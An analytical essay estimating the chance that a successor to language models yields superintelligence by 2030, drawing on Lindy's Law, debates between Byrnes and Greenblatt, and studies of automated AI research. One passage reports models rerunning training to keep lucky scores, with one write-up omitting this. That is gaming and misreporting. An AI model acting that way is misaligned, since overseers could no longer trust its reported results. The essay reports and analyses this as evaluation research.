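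The formula behind these figures takes only a few steps to derive. Suppose the whole gap between two advances lasts T years, t of which have passed, and today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap. The next advance comes within s years if T is no more than t + s, or in other words if the fraction of the gap already behind us, t/T, is at least t/(t + s). That fraction is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, so

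P(next advance within s years) = 1 − t/(t + s) = s/(t + s)

With t = 9 and s = 3, this gives 3/12, or 25%, as Alexander says. With t = 16, the chance reaches 25% after five years and four months, which he rounds to five years.

The formula gives an advance as big as the transformer a 4/13 chance, or about 31%, of arriving within four years, by the end of 2030, though he doesn't calculate this figure himself. The chance reaches 67% after 18 years, in the mid-2040s, and there is a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years.

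A 31% chance of a new paradigm within four years is high enough to support Alexander's argument that it shouldn't be dismissed as a problem for the distant future. But it is less than half of the 67% needed by someone who is confident that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 but not that LLMs will get there. It is equivalent to a constant chance of about 9% a year.

The result also depends heavily on which past advance the missing one is assumed to resemble. The table shows the formula's results for five entries on Alexander's list.

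| Last advance of the required size | Years since | Chance within 4 years | Years until 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning (2024) | 2 | 67% | 4 |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 50% | 8 |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 31% | 18 |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 20% | 32 |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 6% | 118 |

The first row gives exactly the 67% that the confident person needs. But systems that use written reasoning are still based on LLMs, so someone who thinks no LLM-based system will ever be enough can't count advances of that size. The transformer is about the smallest advance this person could count.

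Byrnes expects the successor to LLMs to use something like the brain's learning algorithm, and people have been trying to build brain-like learning machines since the 1950s. Counting from then instead, about 70 years have passed without success, and the chance of success within the next four is about 5%. The 31% estimate is more suitable for someone who thinks many different inventions could replace LLMs, and the 5% estimate for someone who thinks only one could.

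Alexander answers the objection that each discovery is harder than the last by arguing that fields also gain researchers, which in practice keeps the time between advances roughly constant. AI has gained researchers unusually fast, and AI systems will soon contribute too, so he expects a shorter wait than Lindy's Law implies. If the formula is applied to the amount of research instead of the number of years, and the next four years contain as much AI research as the nine years since the transformer, the chance rises from 31% to 50%. That would take 2.25 times as much research per year as the average since 2017, which is quite plausible.

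But most of those researchers work on LLMs. Alexander himself says the leading companies won't risk pursuing a new paradigm while LLMs still improve with scale, so he shouldn't count all their staff as people looking for one.

The biggest gap in the calculation is that an advance as big as the transformer might not be enough for superintelligence. The transformer hasn't produced it in nine years. If the next advance has a 50% chance of being enough, the 31% falls to about 15%. If superintelligence takes two such advances, and the chance of one arriving stays at 9% a year, the chance of getting both within four years is about 5%.

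A figure of 15% is still enough for someone who gives superintelligence by 2030 only a 20% chance, but far too low for the person who needs 67%.

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* reached a similarly modest figure from the price of computing. The commenter roughly estimated that a human brain performs the equivalent of 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations in a lifetime. A training run of that size cost about $200,000 in 2025, and the commenter expected it to cost about $30,000 by 2030. At that price, many groups could afford experiments of this size, which is a reason to expect discoveries even if progress on LLMs stalls.

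Another commenter asked why the relevant amount of computation should be that of one lifetime and not the far larger amount used by all of evolution. The first replied that evolution was extremely wasteful, but agreed that both possibilities deserve some weight. He or she gave AGI about a 20% chance over the next decade if current progress fizzles out. At a steady rate, that is roughly 9% over four years, and the estimate is for AGI, not superintelligence.

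### From discovery to a working system

A discovery in November 2030 would come too late unless developers could turn it into a superintelligence within weeks. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Alexander says most of that time went on scaling up, which the industry has now done. Any leading company willing to bet on a new paradigm could quickly give it enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain.

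If a new paradigm takes two years to develop, it has to be discovered by the end of 2028 to be ready by the end of 2030. The chance of an advance as big as the transformer by then is 2/11, or 18%. If there is only a 50% chance that such an advance would be sufficient, the figure falls to 9%. If development takes five years, as it did for the transformer, the new paradigm can be ready by the end of 2030 only if it has already been discovered.

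Alexander is probably right that five years is too long now, but chips aren't the only thing that takes time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers took many years to learn how best to scale transformers, and that other architectures might need similar effort. For example, developers have to decide how to divide a larger budget between a bigger network and more data, and until 2022 they got this wrong for LLMs.

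Alexander goes further and argues that extrapolating the progress of LLMs may be the best way to forecast AI even if LLMs never reach AGI. In the past, he says, new paradigms have allowed scaling to continue once the old one could no longer turn more computing into better results. If LLMs stop improving, he expects the leading companies to spend a few confused months trying proposals they already have. He expects one to work, and progress to resume where LLMs stopped and at the same rate.

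If he is right, someone who believes in a ceiling can still use LLM trends to predict superintelligence, and the undercutting argument is much weaker. But he assumes that a suitable proposal already exists and that a few months of testing will identify it. He gives no evidence for either assumption, and his own estimate of nine years for the next advance is hard to reconcile with a delay of a few months.

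The account also works best if everyone can see the ceiling. Byrnes expects LLMs to keep improving at some things while remaining bad at others. If he is right, there may be no wall and no moment when the companies change course. There would also be no single point from which progress resumes. An AI that learned from scratch might start out far behind LLMs at mathematics and programming, and it would look like a step backwards for a long time.

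### Byrnes's case for a sudden successor

Byrnes thinks the step backwards would end abruptly. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he regards the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random connections and consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. The design of the whole brain has to fit into our fairly small genome, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet people with this same brain design, unmodified, invented farming, science and computers. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple and very powerful learning algorithm exists, and that nobody knows how it works.

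He guesses that once someone finds the new paradigm, getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research. In the scenario *AI 2027*, LLM developers spend millions of person-years on the same progress. He expects the new paradigm to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence in zero to two years. At the low end, a single training run might pass both points in the same week.

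He thinks this is possible because he expects training to need little computing power. The training run he imagines on a single gaming card would take about a thousandth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-4. In practice, he expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre chips and to train a system from random connections to adult human ability in a couple of weeks.

Byrnes expects so little further research mainly because the new AI wouldn't copy people. An LLM becomes useful early because it imitates human writing, but in his view it then has trouble getting much further. A system that has to work everything out for itself is useless for a long time, but whatever gets it to human level should also take it past that level. AlphaZero learned without human games, and Byrnes says the hard part was reaching the level of a skilled player, after which becoming far better than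 any person took little extra work.

If this is right, four years is plenty of time to develop a new paradigm, and we could infer little about 2030 from the lack of an impressive rival to LLMs in 2028. But the 0 to 2 years begin only when the crucial discovery is nearly complete. A short last stage doesn't make that discovery come any sooner, so Byrnes can expect one and still think the next paradigm is probably 5 to 25 years away.

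Ryan Greenblatt objected in the comments that weaker versions would come first, running on large clusters and perhaps combined with LLMs. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. He also reads the history of Go differently. Go programs took years to pass through the human range, and he estimates that going from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times as much computing.

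Byrnes answered that mixing in imitation would do more harm than good. For example, when Bob says something Alice doesn't understand, she asks what he means. If she had a module in her brain that made her repeat his words in similar situations, she would probably learn less. Greenblatt replied that developers only need to find some way to use human data, whether or not the brain's algorithm would use it by itself.

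Byrnes also challenged people who expect a gradual rise to name an obstacle that would let the AI do impressive things but keep it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. Greenblatt suggests inefficiency, because early versions might need a thousand times as much computing as a human brain to match top experts. He thinks closing that gap would take a while.

Another commenter argued that because evolution works by small improvements, each useful by itself, the brain's algorithm might combine something like 20 separate innovations. Researchers could find a few, get an early form of AGI, and then need a long time to find the rest. Byrnes replied that an AI with only some of the pieces wouldn't do anything LLMs can't already do, so nobody would find it impressive until it was almost finished. A third commenter supported him with an analogy to steam engines. Engineers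 developed them from simpler machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may find that nothing works until the last piece is in place.

This reply partly protects Byrnes's claim by measuring from a later point. The later an AI counts as impressive, the less work remains after that point, but the more must come before it. The total work, which is what matters for a 2030 deadline, doesn't change. Greenblatt's slower version could also meet that deadline if someone discovered the new paradigm in 2027 and it took two years to pass through the human range on existing clusters.

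Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance to an extreme scenario in which a small team with fewer than 32 high-end chips, or the equivalent, goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He gave about 10% to a less extreme one, a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress that arrives before AI can fully automate AI research. Neither estimate has a 2030 deadline. The 3% estimate also excludes any new paradigm that comes from a large company or takes more than two weeks to reach superintelligence, so it isn't an estimate of the chance that LLMs will be replaced.

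### If it exists, why has nobody found it?

Byrnes expects people to object that someone would already have found such a valuable algorithm. He admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare, but lists a few inventions that people could arguably have made years earlier, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also points out that the Riemann hypothesis was still unproven in June 2025, despite the promise of $1 million and lasting fame for a proof. He suggests that the proof might simply be hard to find, and that a hard problem can still have an elegant solution.

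Seventeen months later, Alpöge and Claude proved it. Byrnes's basic point still holds, since a proof existed all along and people failed to find it for more than 150 years. The proof's enormous length weakens the hint that the answer might be elegant, though a shorter proof may exist.

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis also shows that Lindy's Law can mislead. In November 2025 the hypothesis was 166 years old, so the formula would have given a 1/167 (0.6%) chance of a proof within one year. Human forecasters did badly too. One week before the proof appeared, they still expected it in 2035, according to a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The proof was not an isolated case, since other famous problems were also solved in 2026.

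A rule based only on how long people have waited can't account for a new method, such as mathematicians' use of LLMs in 2026. Someone who wants to put the probability of a new paradigm well above 31% could argue that AI researchers now have the same method. This wouldn't prove LLMs could find their own replacement, but their success in mathematics makes that possibility much harder to dismiss.

The comparison has limits, though. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge described guiding the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Two organisations that work on computer-checked mathematics endorsed the proof the next day. A new learning algorithm can't be checked that way, because someone has to train a system with it, possibly a large one, and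 then decide whether the result is promising or merely odd.

### Jumps and small steps

During his exchange with Greenblatt, Byrnes asked what progress in LLM algorithms had consisted of. If most of the gains came from thousands of small refinements, a new paradigm might need years of similar refinement before it became powerful. But if most came from a few big ideas, a new paradigm could become powerful soon after its discovery.

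In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), Byrnes says he thinks the transformer made a huge difference, and that other changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have made training perhaps ten times more efficient in total. That is about 30% a year, much less than the roughly fourfold annual gain Dario Amodei has estimated. Byrnes attributes much of the remaining progress to better data and to engineering that gets more out of particular chips. The engineering gains are limited because a chip can't be used beyond its full capacity. He also includes methods for handling long contexts, which he thinks are very important but can't quantify.

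As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, but costs $73 to train instead of about $43,000. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could come from cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better learning algorithms (5), engineering (2.5) and better data (8), but he chose these factors so that they would multiply to 600. He also says he wrote the post quickly and has never trained an LLM.

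Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Byrnes relied on for much of this, investigated where gains in training efficiency came from. An earlier study had estimated that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They replaced components of a small modern transformer with older ones and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same performance. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. All the tested improvements together, including the switch to transformers, made training 7.9 times more efficient, although multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7.

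They then compared transformers of different sizes with the LSTM, a kind of network commonly used for language before 2017. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the trend holds up to the largest budgets of 2023, switching to transformers cuts the computing needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between network size and data cuts it by a further factor of 3.7, and everything else they included by 2.6. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360.

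Because these factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms, and by that measure the transformer alone accounts for 72% of the total. They describe algorithmic progress as long periods of small refinements separated by rare changes of architecture. The weakness is that they extrapolate the results of small experiments across about five orders of magnitude, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls heroic.

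Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, later studied only the period after the transformer. They took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of the two. Newer text made training 12 times more efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. The gain from recipes is small for six years of work by a very large field, and it is consistent with one big jump followed by modest refinements. But the models were tiny by current standards, and Patel and Han point out that many refinements were valuable because they made much larger training runs possible, a benefit their experiment couldn't measure.

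Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's reviewer guesses that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year once training after pretraining is included, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a yearly fall of between 16-fold and 60-fold for 2023 to 2025. These estimates cover improvements of every kind, including better data, so they are consistent with the finding that changes to the core algorithm have been modest, but they show that a great deal of progress came from other improvements.

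A reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objected that Byrnes had left out some of the most important advances. Byrnes had classed reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks as a change that can't really be measured as efficiency, but it lets a small model do things that once needed a much larger one, so it arguably does improve efficiency. Counting it would add another big jump to the history, this time one after which developers were still using LLMs.

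Byrnes takes the history as mild support for a sudden successor, because it suggests that once people have the right idea, they soon get close to the best it can do. He thinks the case is stronger still for the AI he expects, since it wouldn't depend on collections of human text and would be cheap enough for very fast experiments. This is reasonable evidence for rapid improvement after a discovery, but it doesn't support an early date for the discovery, because in a field that depends on rare jumps, the next one may be far off.

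The transformer's advantage grows with scale, which also poses a problem for Byrnes's view. If the next big idea behaves the same way, it will show its full strength on a large cluster, as Greenblatt expects, and not on one gaming card. Gundlach and colleagues add that such an idea may look unimpressive in small tests, or even do worse than existing methods. A successor to LLMs could therefore already have been published but never tested at scale. Today's huge data centres make such tests easier, provided their owners will spend money on ideas that look mediocre.

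### Who is building something else

The best-known company betting against LLMs is AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun started after leaving Meta in late 2025. It has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In a July talk covered in Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), LeCun explained why he left to build world models. His approach, JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), trains a network to predict an abstract description of what is missing from a scene or will happen next, rather than every pixel, since most pixels don't matter.

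The results so far are early. Tech Times describes preprints from LeCun's circle in late May that supported JEPA's training target mathematically but showed that current models are still brittle. In September Michael Rabbat, one of the company's vice-presidents, said it was in a "research and building phase" and wouldn't discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

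World Labs, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company, already has a platform, Marble, that can create game environments for users to explore, film effects, and settings for robots, but the same summary describes these as demonstrations more than finished products. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) presents world models as the next frontier for researchers who see too many limitations in language models. Much of this work focuses on robots and physical space, so it might produce very useful machines without coming close to an AI that can run a research institute.

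Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised far more money than AMI Labs, but it is unclear whether it belongs on this list. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) says little was known about it beyond its funding, and it may be building a language model.

A billion dollars is a large budget for a research project, but developers spend far more than that on LLMs. Surge AI, which sells them training data, alone had revenue of over $1 billion, according to Epoch AI. Nothing AMI Labs or World Labs has shown publicly would justify raising the chance of a new paradigm by 2030 from 15% to anywhere near 67%.

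Byrnes thinks progress towards the next paradigm depends mainly on researchers who experiment with toy models and put their papers and code online, where very few people pay attention to them. If he is right, the companies with the most money may be the wrong place to look for signs of the next paradigm.

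## Could language models do the research that replaces them?

LLM agents can experiment with toy models, just as people can. An agent can write the code for a small network, train it, read the results and try something else, and a company can run thousands of agents at once. If they found a successor to LLMs soon enough, superintelligence could arrive by 2030 even if LLMs themselves fell short of it. Anyone confident of both claims has to rely heavily on this possibility, because past rates of discovery and the progress of companies now building alternatives support a probability far below the 67% that such confidence requires.

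The difficulty is that the ceiling might apply to this research too, which creates a dilemma:

1. Replacing LLMs will take a more original idea than almost anything else in AI research.
2. LLMs either can have ideas that original or can't.
3. If they can't, they won't find their successor, so people will have to.
4. If they can, the ceiling is too weak to matter, because a system that original would go on to become superintelligent.
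5. So LLMs either won't find a successor or won't need one.

The fourth premise is weak. People invented the transformer without being superintelligent. Discovering a learning algorithm probably takes no more ability than a very good research group has, while a superintelligence has to outperform large organisations at nearly all intellectual work. LLMs could therefore be good enough to find their successor and still have a ceiling well below superintelligence. But they would have to get that good in time, by the end of 2028 if development takes two years.

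Not everyone who believes in a ceiling can use this reply. Byrnes, for example, thinks LLMs can't build new concepts on top of other new concepts. Working out how the brain learns may require doing that.

Byrnes accepts the consequence and expects LLMs to remain research tools. He adds in *Foom & Doom 1* that even if LLMs found the new paradigm almost by themselves, he isn't sure he would care, because he is writing about the more dangerous world that comes afterwards. That is a reasonable choice of subject, but how much LLMs contribute matters to anyone estimating when that world will arrive.

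The first premise is doubtful too. Translation systems had used attention alongside recurrent networks since 2014, and the transformer kept the attention and removed the recurrence. An LLM that knew the literature of 2016 could have suggested that change. The hard part would have been picking it out from thousands of other plausible changes and making it work at scale.

AI research also requires many different abilities. Epoch AI has divided it into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. LLMs could do nearly all of these tasks and leave a few to people, who might then find a successor to LLMs sooner than they would have alone.

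The research might also succeed without anyone having a deep idea. Evolution produced the human brain by trying variations and keeping the ones that worked. LLMs could search learning algorithms in a similar way, and much faster, if a program could score the results.

### Three kinds of recursive improvement

Genewein and colleagues distinguish recursive improvement in code and design, in accumulated data, and in the division of labour. The differences matter because an LLM-based system can improve itself a great deal and still be based on an LLM.

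Improvement in code and design means AI rewriting the programs that train and run AI. Of the three kinds of improvement, only this one could directly produce a new paradigm, because the code contains the learning algorithm. Most changes to the code won't. For example, if an agent makes a training program run twice as fast, the developers get the same LLM for half the price. To produce a new paradigm, an agent would have to change what the system learns from, or how it learns, so thoroughly that its abilities no longer came mainly from an LLM.

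AI can improve through accumulated data, with each generation producing better training material for the next. Genewein and colleagues think this is plausibly already happening with reasoning models. It could bring LLMs much closer to their ceiling, but the result would still be an LLM-based system.

A team of agents can improve its division of labour, perhaps by having some members propose experiments, others write code and others look for mistakes. This also extends the present paradigm. The team can then try more ideas, but if every member is a copy of a model that can't recognise a promising idea, they may all reject it.

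Better data and better teams could still contribute indirectly by making LLMs better at redesigning AI. The dilemma depends on how well LLMs do this research now and which parts of it they fail at, not on whether this feedback would speed up or die out.

### Research that a program can score

Agents have done best on research where a score measures progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and obeying harmful requests disguised by a "jailbreak". Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again.

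The score started from how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each test:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before the new training, and the optimum is a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined the test results with a geometric mean, which drops sharply if a method does poorly on any one test. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is 40%. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and they kept one test hidden from the agents.

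For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Giving an agent a human idea to start from didn't improve its results.

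The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people had to submit their ideas without testing or revising them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the chosen method is. If chance typically moves a score by two points, the best of 150 equally good methods will look about five points better than it is. The human ideas were also easy to beat on three of the seven faults, where none of them improved the score without damaging the model.

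The methods worked on the hidden test for all ten faults, and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so the gains weren't just luck. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, calls the results "early positive signals" and points out that nobody tested whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Chen and colleagues sorted the agents' proposed methods into families and found that their variety stayed flat or fell slightly while the scores rose, so the agents didn't succeed by becoming more inventive. People had also chosen the faults and the tests. This is good evidence that LLMs can improve a method towards a known target, but weaker evidence that they can choose a new target.

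### Searching for a successor by trial and error

Several groups already use this kind of search on AI itself. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has LLMs propose changes to programs and keeps the ones that score better. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite their own code, and the system selects versions by their scores on programming tests. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that changes a network during training, including its data, objective, weight-update rule and architecture. That covers most of what a new paradigm might change, but the company tried the agent on nanochat, so the network was still a language model.

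The AI company Prime Intellect used 18 models in 153 autonomous attempts to speed up the training of a small language model. Some attempts lasted eight days. The company says it has no strong conviction that methods found this way would work at larger scale. If they don't, a search for a successor to language models that tests only small networks might also discard an architecture whose advantages appear only at larger scale.

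The choice of score matters even more. A search that rewards accurate text prediction for a given amount of computing will find better language models. A search for something else might reward how quickly a system masters unfamiliar games from scratch, or how well it uses what it learned in one subject to learn another. LLM agents could write such tests, but people would still have to decide which scores are worth improving, unless LLMs can decide that too.

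If Byrnes is right that training a human-level AI would take about ten data-centre chips and two weeks, this kind of search is more promising than he suggests. A data centre with 100,000 chips could test 10,000 designs every two weeks. Suppose the brain's algorithm combines about 20 separate innovations, as one of his commenters proposed, and LLMs have narrowed each one to two options. The data centre could then test all 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, in about four years. If ten options remained for each innovation, there would be 10²⁰ combinations, far too many to test.

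If a design with three of the right pieces scored slightly higher than a design with two, agents could work out one piece at a time and would need only about 200 tests. But Byrnes thinks a design with only some of the pieces wouldn't do anything LLMs can't already do. A better test might still detect small improvements in how the system learns, long before its abilities become impressive, but nobody knows whether such a test exists for the algorithm he has in mind.

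Cost is less likely to stop the search. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so by the end of 2030 running the same agents would cost less than 1% of what it costs now. The experiments would get cheaper more slowly, because part of the fourfold saving comes from running existing models more efficiently, which wouldn't help an unfamiliar design. Better chips alone give about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, or about five times as much over four years.

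### Inventing a method and writing a paper

A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a model will succeed at research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method for training LLMs after pretraining. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat.

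GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous count. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after adjusting for how much the model's method slowed training and leaving out gains that broke the rules. Even this 15% seems to have come from copying older methods the model knew. Epoch AI's full report gave Claude Fable 5 a figure of 2%, and Owen and Bye say in their summary that the model's technique failed to improve performance.

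Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which let them keep lucky scores. According to the records, both recognised the problem and went ahead. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol's write-up didn't mention the reruns. A person would have to check everything such a researcher produced, which removes much of the benefit of automating the work.

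Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training also fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it, but gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks. The trouble with carrying them out is surprising in models so good at engineering, and it suggests that some of the failure was not due to a lack of originality.

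Epoch's results may differ from those of Chen and colleagues because the agents had different competition and starting points. The agents in the alignment study started from models that nobody had trained against the fault, and they competed with untested human ideas. Epoch's agents already had a strong method to build on, but had to beat one that its inventors had tested and published. Finding a successor to LLMs would be more like Epoch's task, since the existing methods have been refined for years.

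Agents did no better on research that has no single score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main research questions from two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that LLMs adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is receiving data unlike its usual data. The agents had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, hundreds of hours of GPU time and web access. The original authors then marked the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

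They gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, but the engineering had gone well. The agents repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, with technical help on only one software bug. Nine of eleven collaborators had expected beforehand that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The authors also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

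The problems began when those hypotheses failed. In the project on tables, the agent considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents could have a copy review their drafts, and it never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, and both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

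Kirgis and colleagues reran the project on tables, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and many of the same problems appeared. This time the agent spent its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, with only a few hundred dollars going to writing the paper.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the researchers also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon reach superintelligence through runaway self-improvement. But the papers don't seem to have been so borderline that a little bias would change the verdict.

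*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that wrote a manuscript good enough to pass the first round of human review at a conference workshop. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and Kirgis and colleagues report that only one of the system's three manuscripts passed. This shows that AI can produce an acceptable small paper, which is still far from producing a new paradigm.

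### Choosing what to work on

Before testing an idea, a researcher has to judge whether it is worth testing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured this judgment with 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. Experienced researchers had discussed their disagreements and said which proposal in each pair was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing.

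With only 92 pairs, a model whose true agreement rate is 60% could easily score anywhere from 50% to 70%. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that newer models scored near chance and Astra scored below it. The sample is too small to show that models are getting worse at judging safety research, but there is no sign that the progress behind their mathematical results has made them better at it.

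*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals written by six models with the papers people published in 2026. The models had read the literature of four research areas up to 2025. They could identify the problems and general methods a field was taking up, but rarely proposed the particular approaches it went on to use.

Agreement with human researchers is an imperfect measure of originality. In 2016, a proposal to remove recurrence from translation systems would have matched few other papers, and the next paradigm may look just as odd today. *IdeaTaste* partly answers this objection with a blind review by experts. They gave the lowest marks to AI proposals whose ideas no human paper shared, which suggests these were more likely weak ideas than overlooked opportunities. Experts can miss good ideas too, but someone who thinks LLMs are already producing unrecognised breakthroughs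 needs evidence.

### Why a score helps so much

During training, developers can use a score to reward whatever raises it. During use, an agent can make a hundred attempts and keep the one that scores highest, even if the rest are bad. Without a score, the agent has to judge for itself which attempt is best, and its judgement may be no better than its ideas.

When good ideas are rare, a judge who does only slightly better than guessing is almost useless. Suppose that one research proposal in 10,000 would lead to a successor to LLMs. A judge who is right 60% of the time about good and bad proposals alike would approve 60% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones, so about one approved proposal in 6,700 would be good. If an automatic test instead passed 90% of the good proposals and only 0.1% of the bad ones, about one in 12 of the proposals it passed would be good, and a company could afford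 to develop them all. This is only an illustration, because the 60% comes from TASTE, which measures agreement on safety proposals.

Asking more copies of the model for a second opinion helps only if they make different mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper on using AI for safety research, warns that on tasks people find hard to supervise, automated research could produce convincing but wrong results because of systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. In a search for a new paradigm, the same problem could lead thousands of agents to pursue an attractive idea that doesn't work, or to all abandon one that does.

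A finished successor to LLMs would be easy to recognise because it would do things that LLMs can't. Progress towards one would be harder to judge, because the right idea and many wrong ones may all produce mediocre results for years, and nobody can check an unfinished learning algorithm the way the proof assistant Lean checks a lemma.

Kirgis and colleagues found one reason to expect improvement. The AI reviewers noticed many of the same flaws as the human experts, even though the agents didn't act on them. If AI is better at judging research than doing it, developers could train agents using its judgements as a score. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

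### Engineers, research tools or researchers

AI companies already use their models heavily for research, but they don't claim to have automated it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) puts all three GPT-5.6 models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. FutureSearch reports that, according to Google, Gemini 4 Argon has not reached Google's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research. FutureSearch puts the chance of a reported crossing by late 2027 at roughly 30%.

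According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that full self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor without human help, hadn't happened but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". It also said that Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, with people making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. That claim doesn't cover the paradigm shifts themselves, and the few decisions people still make may include the ones that would lead to a new kind of AI.

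OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved the company's researchers several weeks. But when Epoch asked Sol to invent a training method, it achieved only 15% of SDPO's gain. Applying known methods to a new model, as Sol did with Luna, can make LLMs better and cheaper without bringing anyone closer to replacing them.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects this difference to last. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he predicts that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to train AI on large numbers of chips. Speed and cost are easy to measure, so agents can keep improving them. He also thinks AI could automate pretraining research within two or three years, at least for choosing data and architectures for "our current class of models". But he doesn't expect any of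 this to make the models "dramatically different in nature".

Lambert's forecast fits the evidence well and is compatible with a ceiling. It is less helpful to someone who also expects superintelligence by 2030, because it leaves people to supply the ideas. People might supply them sooner, though, since Lambert says coding agents have already made research much easier. He also says good ideas may become much more valuable than good execution.

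The size of this effect depends on how much of the work is engineering. Suppose engineering takes up 70% of the time between major advances and LLMs reduce that to nothing. The other 30% remains, so research goes about 3.3 times as fast. If an advance as big as the transformer had a 9% chance of arriving each year at the old pace, its chance of arriving within four years would rise from 31% to about 72%. If there is a 50% chance that such an advance is enough for superintelligence, the chance of reaching superintelligence this way within four years is about 36%.

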